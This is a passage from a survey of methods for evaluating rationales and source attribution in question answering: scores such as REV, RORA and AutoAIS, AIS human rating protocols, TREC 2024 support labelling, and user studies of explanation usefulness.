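REV = log p(answer | rationale and vacuous sentence) − log p(answer | vacuous sentence)

If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, REV is 0.47 in natural logarithms. A rationale that adds nothing scores 0, and one that makes the answer less likely scores below 0. Chen and colleagues compared explanations from four sources on 230 commonsense questions from ECQA. REV ranked the sources in the same order as human raters did, but RQ did not.

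A high REV does not mean that the answer is right. Chen and colleagues also scored step-by-step explanations from the language models GPT-3 and LaMDA. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%, but LaMDA's explanations had the higher average REV, 0.99 compared with 0.92. For both models, explanations of wrong answers scored about as well as explanations of right ones. REV also does not measure whether the explanation is true.

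Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found another problem. The vacuous sentence may itself give the answer away, and then a good explanation has almost nothing left to add. Their own score tries to discount the words that leak the answer:

1. Train a small model to guess the answer from the rationale alone, and find the words it relies on. A small model is unlikely to follow the reasoning, so these are probably leaks.
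2. Have another model rewrite those words to suit each possible answer, leaving the rest of the rationale alone.
3. Train the evaluating model on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it to rely on what they have in common. RORA is the gain in log probability over a model that sees only the question.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on StrategyQA's yes/no questions. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human rationale lists three facts: Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. With a good scoring method, these facts should score well above a bare statement of the answer, and adding "The answer is True" should barely change their score. The table gives averages over the test questions. Figures are comparable only within a column because the scales differ.

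| Rationale | RORA | REV | RQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.138 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | 0.406 |
| The question restated as a claim | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.376 |
| The answer alone | 0.038 | 0.147 | 0.406 |

REV and RQ both gave the human-written facts the lowest score of the four. Jiang and colleagues then had people rate explanations that four language models wrote for 229 of the questions. The correlation with these ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. RORA ranked the four models as the raters did, with GPT-4 first and Flan-T5 last, whereas REV put Flan-T5 first. RORA's correlation is still modest, though, and neither score tests whether an explanation is true or compares it with a passage, so an invented fact that points to the answer could score well on both.

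### A user study with HotpotQA

One HotpotQA question asks for the area of the desert that surrounds the town of Ghanzi. The gold evidence is one sentence placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari and another giving the Kalahari's area as 900,000 km². A system gave the right area but highlighted only the first sentence and an irrelevant one about Ghanzi. It got full marks for the answer and 0.5 for both sentence F1 and joint F1, although the highlighted text doesn't give the area. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, used this example to argue that overlap scores don't measure whether the rationale fits the answer. The scores also penalise a rationale that shows where a wrong answer came from, though it could help a reader reject that answer.

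They proposed two alternatives that need no gold evidence. The first, LocA, measures how often the answer appears inside the highlighted sentences. It equals I / (1 + O), where I is the share of answers inside those sentences and O is the share outside. The second, FARM, is an erasure score based on changed answers instead of probabilities. For one existing model, removing up to four highlighted sentences changed 77% of the answers, and removing up to four other sentences changed 16%. FARM divides the first figure by one plus the second, which gives 0.66.

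To find out which scores matched what readers do, Schuff and colleagues asked 40 participants to judge whether answers to the same 25 HotpotQA questions were correct. Three groups each saw the output of a different system, either an existing model from 2019 or one of two modified versions of it. One version, Select & Forget, chose its answer using only the sentences it had highlighted. The other had an extra term in its training to tie the answer to the explanation. A fourth group saw the gold answers and evidence. Schuff and colleagues discarded the 12% of responses where the participant already knew the answer or took less than 15 seconds or more than five minutes.

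| System | Joint F1 | Recall of gold sentences | LocA | Correct judgements | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 model | 52.5 | 85.3 | 60.5 | Baseline | Baseline |
| Select & Forget | 50.7 | 85.5 | 70.6 | +9.2 points | −9.3 points |
| Extra training term | 49.7 | 93.3 | 67.9 | +10.8 points | −6.4 points |

The first three columns come from the whole development set, and the last two give changes as a share of all judgements. The ranking by joint F1 was the exact reverse of the ranking by correct judgements. The ranking by LocA matched the ranking for wrong answers accepted, the error that matters most when a mistake is dangerous. The figures also imply that the extra training term reduced the rejection of right answers by about 4 points, while Select & Forget left it almost unchanged.

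Schuff and colleagues concluded that F1 is not suited to measuring the quality of a system's explanations. Their result for joint F1 is striking, but their case for the new scores is weaker. Three systems can be ordered in only six ways, so an unrelated score has a one-in-six chance of matching the order given by any one human measure. The study compared 19 scores with ten such measures, so some matches could be due to chance. An ordinary score, the recall of gold sentences, also matched the order for correct judgements. One plausible reason is that a reader can skip an irrelevant sentence but can't use a missing one. LocA also has a flaw, since it would give full credit to the baseball sentence because the wrong answer, 30, appears in it.

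Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) followed up in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* by collecting human ratings of ten real systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard and five artificial ones, such as one that paired correct answers with random sentences. Automatic scores correlated poorly with the ratings, and they became less informative the more researchers used them as targets. However, people's ratings of a system can differ from how well it helps them make decisions. The paper cites an experiment in which people preferred one decision aid but performed better with another.

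### Human rationales under erasure

Evidence that people mark often does badly on erasure scores, which suggests that the scores don't reliably measure the quality of evidence. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) found this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, using six datasets and four types of model. In five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for simpler models such as logistic regression.

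Sometimes the annotator left out necessary context. To support the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, an annotator marked "It was released on July 1, 1997" but not the earlier sentence that names the album. Without that name, the model's confidence fell sharply. In other cases the annotation was sensible and the model was at fault. In one description a man "sits" on a couch, while in the claim he is "laying down" on it. An annotator marked those words as the contradiction, but the model couldn't detect it from them alone.

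A model's default answer can distort the scores in the other direction. One model for detecting personal attacks in comments predicted "not an attack" even when it received no text, so an empty rationale for a harmless comment looked almost perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues suggest comparing each score with the model's output on empty input. In the earlier example, the rationale alone gives a probability of 0.85 and the full text gives 0.90. If empty input gives 0.10, the rationale accounts for 94% of the difference made by the full text. If empty input gives 0.80, it accounts for only half.

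Another problem, Carton and colleagues point out, is that a rationale consisting of the entire text does well on both erasure scores, although it saves the reader no reading. They propose deleting random words from the rationale and measuring how fast sufficiency falls. A slow fall suggests that many of the words were irrelevant or redundant.

Developers can also raise the scores without improving the model or its explanations. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly increased a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. Erasure scores depend on how the model handles texts with words removed, which no user would give it. These texts look unlike normal ones, so a model can treat the two differently.

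### Right answers without the full chain

In 2020, Ho and colleagues tested whether multi-step questions require every sentence in their gold evidence, as they are supposed to. They used a single-hop model, which was not designed to combine evidence from several paragraphs. It reached an answer F1 of 64.6 on HotpotQA, higher than the 59.0 reached by Yang and colleagues' multi-step model in 2018. On Ho and colleagues' own dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, the single-hop model reached 55.9, which suggests that fewer of those questions had shortcuts.

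Current models can also answer correctly without the evidence for every step in the chain. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took questions that DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max had answered correctly, removed the evidence for one step at a time and asked again. On average, the models then failed to answer correctly in only 16.6% of cases on HotpotQA, 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 27.4% on MuSiQue. Removing a similar amount of background text hardly affected accuracy. When the models still answered correctly without the evidence, they may have remembered the answer, found another route through the text, or guessed from a cue, such as the text mentioning only one museum.

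Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions to block these routes, replacing the names with invented ones and adding false trails. In one example, Evan Hale's son and nephew each wrote a manuscript, and the two manuscripts are on display at different museums. A model that skips the family relationship can't tell which museum is right. In the rebuilt questions, removing a step prevented a correct answer 94.4% of the time. With the full text, the models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the questions correctly, so the questions were still answerable.

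Because of these shortcuts, a high joint F1 does not prove that a rationale is faithful. A model that has memorized the answer can still learn to highlight the expected sentences and get a perfect score.

### Evidence that appears more than once

Removing the gold evidence can also leave an answer unchanged because the same fact appears elsewhere. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this happens in long documents with charts and tables. One question asks what share of voters had seen more mudslinging than in past elections. The gold evidence is a chart on page 7 that gives 92%. The text on page 7 repeats the figure, and so do a chart and a sentence on page 34. The benchmark marks a citation to page 34 as wrong, even though that page also supports the answer.

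In MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of questions about long PDFs, 19.5% of the test questions had at least one required fact repeated outside the gold evidence. In MMDocRAG, where systems choose from 15 candidate quotations, a quotation outside the gold set supplied a required fact by itself in 28% of questions. Claude, a language model, did the original annotation. Two people reviewed 60 questions and mostly agreed with it, but they found copies it had missed, so the true rates may be nearer a third. Repetition varied widely by document type, affecting 54% of questions about financial reports and 4% of those about tutorial slides.

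Leaving valid evidence out of the gold set can greatly lower F1 on a single question. In one MMDocRAG example, the gold evidence is a table, but a sentence in the text gives the same scores as the table. GPT-4.1 cited both. Its F1 is 0.67 if only the table counts as correct (precision 1/2, recall 1), and 1 if the sentence counts too.

Yuan and colleagues rescored the published outputs of 91 systems, accepting a cited copy of a fact in place of the gold quotation. GPT-4.1 stayed first, but among the 65 stronger systems, 11% of pairs swapped order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th, and a small model trained for the task rose from 20th to 4th. The original score had favoured systems that cite every copy of a fact over those that cite one adequate source, which may be less work for a reader to check. Most of these models are older, so their ranking is of little current interest, but the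 same scoring problem would affect new models.

Repetition also undermines erasure scores, because when one copy of a fact is deleted, the model can still read another. Yuan and colleagues gave four models six pages that included a copy of the relevant fact, and covered the gold evidence on questions the models had answered correctly. Between 76% and 94% of the answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they had annotated, the range fell to 20–53%. An erasure test that removes only the gold evidence would therefore often score it as unnecessary, even though the answer depended on the fact it contains. Yuan and colleagues tested only 25 to 32 questions per model, which they chose to include copies.

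The obvious remedy, listing every acceptable source for each fact, is hard to automate. Matching numbers and key phrases wrongly identified many sources as copies, because a figure such as 41% can recur with a different meaning. One small model used as a judge missed 24 of the 49 copies in which a picture repeated text or text repeated a picture, and another missed 13.

### Comparing versions of one system

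Despite these faults, automatic scores are useful where human studies would be hard to run. Once a dataset exists, a developer can score thousands of rationales after every change to a system, and anyone with the same outputs will get the same overlap score. Erasure also takes little compute, since comprehensiveness and sufficiency for a fixed rationale each need only one extra run of the model per item, whereas testing every word separately needs one run per word. By comparison, Schuff and colleagues' study needed 40 people to compare three systems and the gold evidence on 25 questions.

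*Compiled Memory* describes a problem that such scores can catch. Its developers were improving GPT-4o's instructions for HotpotQA by extracting lessons from earlier attempts. One version of the method drew lessons only about reaching the answer. Answer F1 rose, but F1 for the supporting sentences fell, which a test of answers alone would not have shown. The developers then changed the method to draw lessons about both, and added an explicit instruction that a better answer with worse evidence was not an improvement.

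Comparing versions on the same questions also removes some sources of error. If an annotator left out a valid sentence, both versions are scored against the same incomplete key. But the errors do not cancel when a change affects how much the system cites. A new version that stops citing duplicates may lose recall without becoming harder to check, and one that highlights whole paragraphs may gain recall while giving the reader more to search. Reporting precision, recall and the number of highlighted sentences separately would show such changes, which a single F1 can hide. DeYoung and colleagues similarly did not want any one score to decide the ranking on ERASER, so they preferred to call its leaderboard a "results board". They also did not claim that their measures were the best available.

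## Human ratings of whether a passage supports an answer

A person who reads the passage can accept evidence that no annotator marked in advance, which an overlap score would miss. This matters most for systems that write free text and choose their own sources. But human ratings take time and money, and the results depend on the raters' instructions and on how researchers combine the ratings.

Much of this work follows Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a protocol that Rashkin and colleagues published in 2021. Raters answer yes or no to whether the answer is understandable on its own and whether the passage supports all of it.

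### One judgement, step by step

In one example from the raters' instructions, a user asks when the subway opened in New York, and the system replies that it first opened "in late 1904".

At the first stage, the rater sees only the question and the reply, and decides whether everything in the reply makes sense. Here it does, because the question makes clear which subway the reply is about. If it did not, the rating would end there. In another example, the question is how many championships Michael Jordan won and the reply is "it is the best team in the NBA". The rater cannot tell what "it" refers to, so there is no claim to compare with a passage.

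At the second stage, the rater also sees the passage, a paragraph about the New York City Subway that gives 1904 as the opening year. The statement "According to the document, the subway first opened in late 1904" is inaccurate because the passage doesn't give the time of year. The correct label is therefore "not fully attributable", even though the reply is true. The subway opened in October 1904.

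Raters also have to ignore whether the reply answers the question. For example, one system was asked in what era the British Invasion in music happened, and it replied with a list of the bands that led the movement. The raters marked the reply as supported because the passage names the same bands.

Raters can flag an item that is impossible to judge, which removes their rating of it from the results. The instructions give the example of a passage that says where "the event" will take place but never names the event.

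### From five votes to a score

Five raters judge each item and the majority decides. One system stated that Ann Veneman received an award from a University of California college in 2009. The passage describes the award but refers to the recipient only as "she" and "Veneman". Three of the five raters marked the statement as unsupported, so one different vote would have reversed the result. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that later users of the protocol might separate unanimous verdicts from split ones.

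Much like the passage about the unnamed event, the Veneman passage doesn't fully identify its subject. Flagging removes a rating from the results, whereas a "no" lowers the system's score, so two teams could report different scores for the same system if one flags more readily.

The support score is the share of understandable replies that the passage supports, so it leaves out replies that failed the first stage. Without training for the task, one small language model gave understandable replies 43% of the time, and the passage supported 82.6% of those. After training, 99% of its replies were understandable, and the passage supported 87.9% of those. The support score rose by only about five points, but the share of all replies that passed both stages rose from 36% to 87%.

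### Training, time and agreement

The raters were nine full-time paid workers in Hyderabad, India, with no background in linguistics. They began with a pilot of 50 to 100 items and had to justify every rating in writing. Rashkin and colleagues used the justifications to find common errors and revise the instructions. The raters later collected cases they found hard. The researchers resolved these and added the recurring ones to the guidelines.

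In the pilot, a rater took about 375 seconds per conversational answer. This fell to 137 seconds once raters no longer had to write justifications, and to 73 seconds with practice. News summaries still took 264 seconds, probably because the rater had to check them against a whole article. With five raters per item, one short answer takes about six minutes of paid work even at the fastest rate.

The table shows how well the raters agreed. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance, like Cohen's kappa, but works with any number of raters.

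| Material | Understandable: alpha between raters | Supported: pairs of raters agreeing | Supported: alpha between raters | Supported: alpha with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in a conversation (QReCC) | 0.91 | 89% | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Replies in informal chat (Wizard of Wikipedia) | 0.60 | 88% | 0.79 | Not measured |
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 0.46 | 89% | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Descriptions of tables (ToTTo) | 0.84 | 92% | 0.74 | Not measured |

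The experts, two of the paper's authors, rated 50 conversational answers and 50 summaries and were generally stricter than the raters. Their agreement with the raters on whether a summary was understandable was no better than chance (alpha = −0.04). One summary, which reported a lecturer's view that anyone can improve their tasting skills in four hours, was clear to the raters but not to the experts.

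For conversational answers, most disagreements about support concerned names. One reply stated that John Mayer created a charity called the Back to You fund in 2002. The passage attributes the fund only to "mayer", and the experts marked the reply as unsupported. But the next sentence of the passage mentions the fund's auctions of "john mayer items", so the raters' verdict that the reply was supported seems at least as reasonable. The raters may have agreed with one another partly because they had trained together on the same hard cases. A different team could be just as consistent while judging support differently.

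Human-written text can also score badly. The passages supported only 54% of the human-written news summaries and 16% of the human-written chat replies. The workers who wrote the replies could add opinions and personal details, and one mentioned having parents from Kentucky. A low support score can therefore reflect a chatty style rather than false information.

### Attributed QA

In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) applied the protocol to systems that return a short answer and one Wikipedia paragraph as evidence. They again used the majority judgment of five raters, but counted an answer only if it passed both stages, so that every system's score had the same denominator.

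On 1,000 real Google queries, the best standard system passed the human check 65.5% of the time, with a standard error of 1.5 points. It first retrieved paragraphs and then took its answer from the top one. Another system used a much larger language model to generate an answer without retrieval, then searched for a matching paragraph. It passed only 55.6% of the time, although its answers matched the dataset's reference answers more often (49.5% compared with 41.1%). Across all systems, the correlation between matching the reference and passing the human check was only 0.45. Some reference answers were out of date, and some questions had several valid answers.

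Bohnet and colleagues also show how skipped items can make a result hard to interpret. An earlier evaluation of GopherCite, a language model that supports its answers with quotations, reported 80% accuracy. The evaluation kept only 115 of the 307 questions given to raters because they had skipped items on the rest. If raters tended to skip the harder cases, the true accuracy would be lower.

### Passages in another language

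Muller, Wieting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*, studied a system that answers questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu, often using English passages. One set of raters worked in the language of the question and another in English, with machine translation where necessary. Three raters judged each item, and an answer counted as supported if at least two of them said the passage supported it.

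When raters worked in the language of the question, agreement with the majority ranged from 86.0% for Japanese to 91.9% for Bengali. These figures are inflated because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. With three raters, even a split vote gives 67% agreement. If the published figure is the share of individual votes that match the majority, 86% means the raters split on roughly 42% of the Japanese items.

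The two sets of raters disagreed on 4% to 11% of items. In one case, the question was how many countries there are in the United States, the answer was 50, and the passage described a country "composed of 50 states". English-speaking raters accepted the answer and Telugu-speaking raters did not. Muller and colleagues suspect the English speakers knew the country well enough to read the question loosely. The AIS definition of support relies on a "generic hearer", but actual raters bring their own background knowledge.

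The study also found that, among answers that exactly matched the reference, 47% in Japanese and 7% in Telugu had no support in any passage the system had used. For example, the system correctly named Burmese as the mother tongue of the Marma people, but the passage describes the Burmese language without mentioning the Marma. Comparing answers with the reference can also mark a supported answer wrong. Asked for the largest organ in the human body, the system answered "skin", which the passage supports, but the reference answer was "the liver".

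### Specialists judging their own field

Most raters know little about the topics they judge. But in *EXPERTQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), 484 specialists from 32 fields judged answers to questions they had written themselves. All had formal training and at least three years of work in their field. One question asks for the stage of a particular oesophageal cancer and its possible treatments.

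For each sentence in an answer, the specialists labelled the support from the cited evidence as complete, partial or missing. They separately labelled whether the sentence was correct and whether its source was reliable. They then edited the answer to fix any faults.

The annotators earned $15 an hour and took 13.83 minutes per answer on average, so they made about $3.50 per answer before bonuses. Answers averaged about six sentences, so each sentence took a little over two minutes, including editing.

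Only one specialist judged each answer, so there is no measure of how often two specialists would agree. Malaviya and colleagues reviewed the labels on 60 questions in engineering and 60 in medicine, and agreed with most types of label more than 85% of the time. But they were confirming or rejecting existing labels, which usually produces more agreement than labelling independently.

About 35% of the medical claims and 31% of the legal claims had incomplete support. Support also varied by type of system. Without a search tool, GPT-4 often cited plausible websites such as nasa.gov, but more than 60% of the time the page's content did not match the claim. These systems date from 2023, so the rates are of historical interest, but the distinction between support, correctness and reliability is still useful.

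### Full and partial support

AIS gives an answer with one unsupported detail the same rating as an answer with no support. A scheme with a middle category distinguishes the two, but researchers then have to decide how much credit to give partial support.

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, used three labels: full, partial and no support. TREC is a series of shared evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One of its 2024 tasks was to answer open-ended questions with citations. Human assessors and GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, labelled the same 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage, and the published totals let readers compare scoring rules on those pairs.

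| Scoring rule | Human assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Only full support counts | 41% | 46% |
| Partial support earns half credit | 53% | 64% |
| Full and partial support both count | 65% | 82% |

The gap between the assessors and the model is five points under the strictest rule and 17 under the most generous. Thakur and colleagues gave half credit for partial support. They also reported two scores, because systems can cite too much or too little. Suppose an answer has three sentences, one fully supported by its citation, one partially supported by its citation, and one with no citation. The answer earns 1.5 points. Weighted precision divides those points by the two citations to give 0.75, and weighted recall divides them by the three sentences to give 0.5.

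Some studies use both thresholds at once. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark for long, cited research reports. A citation counts towards the benchmark's precision score if it supports the claim fully or partially, but a claim counts towards the recall score only if it has full support.

Instructions also differ on what raters should do when unsure. The AIS instructions for news summaries tell raters who are unsure of the meaning to lean towards marking the summary as unclear. The TREC instructions to GPT-4o ask only for its "best judgment". None of these studies gave the same raters two versions of the instructions, so they can't show how much this wording alone would change the labels. Chiang and Lee's experiments with highlighting suggest that the effect could be large.

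### AutoAIS

Because human ratings are expensive, researchers have tried to automate them. AutoAIS gives the passage and the claim to a language model trained to recognise whether one text implies another, a relation called entailment. The model returns a score between 0 and 1, and AutoAIS counts a score of at least 0.5 as support.

Bohnet and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between systems' AutoAIS scores and their human ratings. On individual questions, the correlation was much lower and varied between systems. They therefore recommend AutoAIS for comparing systems during development, but advise against relying on its score for any single answer.

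The human rating of the best system rose from 65.5% to 71.4% when it used AutoAIS to choose its evidence, so the method found better paragraphs. But people rated systems that chose evidence this way lower than their AutoAIS scores would have predicted. The paragraph with the highest AutoAIS score was not always the one people found most convincing.

ExpertQA was a harder test because its claims are longer and more technical. Measured against the specialists' labels, AutoAIS had a precision of 88% but a recall of only 38%, so it rejected most of the claims they considered supported. Malaviya and colleagues describe two common causes:

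- AutoAIS can miss a step that needs background knowledge. One claim recommends calcium carbonate for raising the pH of water. The passage recommends alkalis, and a specialist knows that calcium carbonate is one.
- Support can be spread over several sources. One sentence lists two radiological signs of fetal death and cites a different passage for each. The specialist accepted the sentence, but AutoAIS rejected it.

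These errors affected some systems more than others. Malaviya and colleagues ran AutoAIS on claims that needed a citation and that the specialists had judged completely supported, so an ideal scorer would accept all of them. AutoAIS gave an average score of 0.78 to a system that searched Google before answering, and 0.24 to one that answered first and searched for evidence afterwards. A developer relying on AutoAIS would overestimate the difference between the two designs. The correlation of 0.96 on short factual answers doesn't guarantee a fair comparison on longer ones.

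Training the same model further on part of ExpertQA raised its recall substantially, to 91%, while its precision fell slightly, to 82%. Muller and colleagues needed only 250 labelled examples to train PaLM 2, a larger language model, to judge support with 92% to 96% accuracy in their five languages. This was a modest improvement over a simple program that looked for the answer's exact words in the passage. That program reached 86% to 90%, partly because most passages did not support the answer, so "no" was usually correct.

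### TREC 2024: labelling from scratch or correcting a model

The TREC comparison covered 45 systems and 36 queries, including one about how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. The systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, which was too many to check, so the assessors and GPT-4o judged only the first passage cited for each sentence. For 22 queries, the assessors labelled each pair of sentence and passage from scratch. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label and could correct it.

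When the assessors worked from scratch, they and GPT-4o chose the same label for 56% of pairs. Given how often each side used each label, they would agree on about 34% by chance, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.33. GPT-4o was usually more lenient, choosing "no support" for 18% of pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors.

When the assessors corrected the model's labels, agreement rose to 72% and kappa to about 0.57. Part of the increase could come from the different queries. People who see a suggested label may also keep it when they are unsure, so the 72% isn't independent evidence that the model was right. The assessors still overruled serious errors. In both conditions, GPT-4o chose "full support" and the assessor chose "no support" for about 6% of pairs, so the extra agreement came from fewer mild disagreements.

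Thakur and colleagues then asked who was right when the two sides differed. Another person labelled 537 of the disputed pairs from scratch.

| How the assessors had worked | New judge agreed with assessor | New judge agreed with GPT-4o | New judge agreed with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 31% | 51% | 18% |
| Correcting GPT-4o's labels | 37% | 52% | 11% |

This result favours the model, but it relies on one person's judgement and covers only the pairs where the first two labels differed. The new judge was also lenient, choosing "full support" for half of the pairs. A second model, Llama 3.1, also usually agreed with GPT-4o, with a kappa of 0.60 on the pairs from the first condition. That is weaker evidence than another person's agreement, since two language models may share biases. Both models labelled about half of the disputed pairs "partial support".

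Both the assessors and GPT-4o made errors. The assessors sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. One marked "no support" for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift dated Joe Jonas when both were 19, although the passage gives both ages. Assessors also occasionally accepted a claim that the passage didn't mention, perhaps because they already believed it. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, treated police and security specialists as the same, or chose "partial support" because the sentence and the passage shared a theme.

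These differences mattered less for ranking the 45 systems. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between GPT-4o and the assessors was above 0.79, so they put roughly nine out of ten pairs of systems in the same order. GPT-4o could therefore have replaced the assessors for producing a rough ranking, but not for deciding whether a particular citation supports a particular sentence.

### Citations in deep-research reports

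Hwang and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer systems that search many scientific papers and write long reports. They hired five specialists, mostly in computer science, at an average of $31 an hour. Comparing three reports in detail took about 90 minutes and cost roughly $47. The work included checking the citations for five to eight central claims in each report, marking irrelevant passages and ranking the reports.

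At first the specialists and the model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, each chose which claims to check. They agreed on how a pair of reports compared on citations in only 50% to 63% of cases, even though ties were allowed. Some of this disagreement arose because they checked different claims. In a follow-up study, Hwang and colleagues gave both the same claims. The specialists and the model then agreed 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim (citation recall) and 75% of the time on which citations were relevant to it (citation precision). Leaving out one system, Elicit, raised these figures to 75% and 81%. The model was usually more lenient, as GPT-4o had been in the TREC study.

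These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. If both sides had marked three quarters of the claims as supported, for example, 69% agreement would mean a kappa of only 0.17.

Greater expertise did not increase people's agreement with the model. In the first round, specialists' agreement with the model on citation recall was 63% for questions near their own field and 53% for questions they had written about topics they knew intimately. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature well have more specific expectations about how much evidence a claim needs. The difference could also be due to chance, since the two groups had only 60 and 75 comparisons.

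### When the model also reads a rationale

In the studies above, the model judge saw a claim and a passage. In some question-answering systems, the judge also reads a rationale written by another model. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, tested whether a faulty rationale can mislead the judge. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote an answer and a rationale for each of 400 questions from MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. In a separate call, the same model then judged whether the evidence supported the answer.

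Zhang and Wu kept the evidence and the proposed answer fixed and changed only the rationale. The judge saw the original, a harmless paraphrase, a version with a key name or date replaced, a version that pointed to a different answer, or no rationale. When the judge was told to check the rationale, the paraphrase changed its verdict on whether the evidence supported the answer in 1% to 4% of cases, and the corrupted versions changed it in 34% to 55%. Without that instruction, the corrupted versions still changed 10% to 22% of verdicts.

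Whether the judge should treat such a change as an error depends on what it is assessing. A bad rationale doesn't alter whether the evidence supports the answer, but a judge assessing everything the user will see should reject the corrupted version. A single "supported" label had mixed these two judgements. On HotpotQA, Zhang and Wu had the judge assess the answer, the rationale and the whole output separately. When a name or date in the rationale was replaced, the judge marked the answer as supported in 90% of cases, but accepted the rationale and the whole output in only 12% each.

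The more worrying cases are those where the judge model accepted a corrupted rationale. To see whether a person would do the same, Zhang and Wu had an annotator label 50 items, ten of which were such cases. The annotator saw the question, evidence, answer and rationale, but not the model's verdict. The annotator accepted one of the ten corrupted rationales and rejected the other nine or marked them as unclear.

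With only ten cases, a result of nine out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%, even if the sample were random. It was not random, because Zhang and Wu deliberately filled the audit with cases that would be informative about the model's failures. The result shows that a person can catch faults the model misses, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use. Two rounds of human labelling on the 50 items agreed 88% of the time (kappa 0.77), so the labels were fairly consistent.

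The model may also have detected errors in outputs it accepted. On HotpotQA, it accepted 66 outputs in which a name or date had been replaced, but when asked separately about the rationale, it marked 54 of the 66 as faulty. Asking about the answer and the rationale separately may therefore be a cheaper remedy than a human check, although someone would have to test this on errors that occur naturally. Zhang and Wu found errors of this kind in 11 of 100 unaltered rationales.

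### Unreliable sources and unnoticed faults

A source can fully support a claim and still be wrong, a problem AIS does not address. In ExpertQA, one system cited a blog comment in answer to a question about breast cancer, and specialists did not consider the source fully reliable for about 51% of the medical claims. If a system makes a mistake and cites a web page that repeats it, the claim will pass a support check even with a stricter rater or a better model judge.

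Support ratings also don't measure what an ordinary reader would notice. The AIS instructions warn raters that fluent replies may contain small errors, and tell them to read as carefully as they would when proofreading. Someone who asks a chatbot when the subway opened gets no such warning and may never look at the passage. If raters find that 88% of a system's answers are fully supported, we still don't know how many of the other 12% its users would catch.

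## Tests of whether a rationale helps a person answer or predict

Raters can establish that a passage supports an answer, but not that the rationale helps anyone. To measure that, researchers give people a task and compare how well they do with different rationales, or with none. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked people whether Alan Greenspan, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, had lived through at least a baker's dozen (13) of presidents. A language model's rationale gave Greenspan's birth year, 1926, and listed 14 presidencies from Roosevelt to Trump. Researchers could use this rationale in three kinds of test:

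1. People see the question and the rationale but no other text, and try to answer. Their accuracy shows whether the rationale contains enough information.
2. People answer the question, see the rationale and answer again. The change shows what the rationale adds to their own knowledge.
3. People see the model's answer and rationale, and predict how the model will answer a related question, such as whether Greenspan had lived through at least 15 presidents. A rationale that makes such predictions easier has higher simulatability.

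In the third test, a participant who counts the names would predict that the model will answer "no". The correct answer is "yes", because the list leaves out Coolidge and Hoover. If the model answers "no", the participant gets full marks for the prediction, whether or not they noticed that the answer is wrong.

### Answering from the extracted text alone

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) ran the first kind of test on a method called FRESH. In FRESH, one model selects an extract from the text, and a second model makes the decision. The extract is faithful because the second model reads nothing else.

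The test used 100 items from MultiRC, in which people judge whether a proposed answer to a question is true. One question is how a mirror reflection differs from the actual image, and the proposed answer is that they are exactly the same. A reader can reject this from the passage's sentence about the image being reversed, but not from the sentence about waving at your reflection alone. Three crowd workers judged each item from an extract, and the majority judgment counted. The automatic extracts were about a fifth of the passage, roughly as long as those human annotators had marked.

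| Who or what chose the extract | Correct with one continuous stretch | Correct with separate words |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 87% (text as marked) | Not tested |
| FRESH | 69% | 65% |
| An earlier method, from 2016 | 57% | 66% |
| Random choice | 65% | 58% |

With 100 items, each figure has a margin of error of roughly seven to ten points, so FRESH's continuous extracts were not clearly better than random ones, though the human extracts were. The workers also felt about as confident with random extracts (2.85 on a scale from 1 to 4) as with FRESH's (2.78).

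FRESH's extracts contained most of what its own model could use. That model scored an F1 of 0.67 from the extracts, and a similar model scored 0.68 from the full passage. But both models did poorly, and an extract that faithfully shows why a model made a poor decision may not help a person make a better one. These were 2020 models, and a stronger model might choose better text.

Random extracts are an important comparison because some tasks are easy from almost any part of the text. When the workers judged whether film reviews were positive, they were right 92% of the time with FRESH's continuous extracts and 84% of the time with random ones. Jain and colleagues did not include a group that saw no text, so it is unclear how much of the 65% on MultiRC came from the random extracts and how much from common sense.

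### Rationales that reveal the answer

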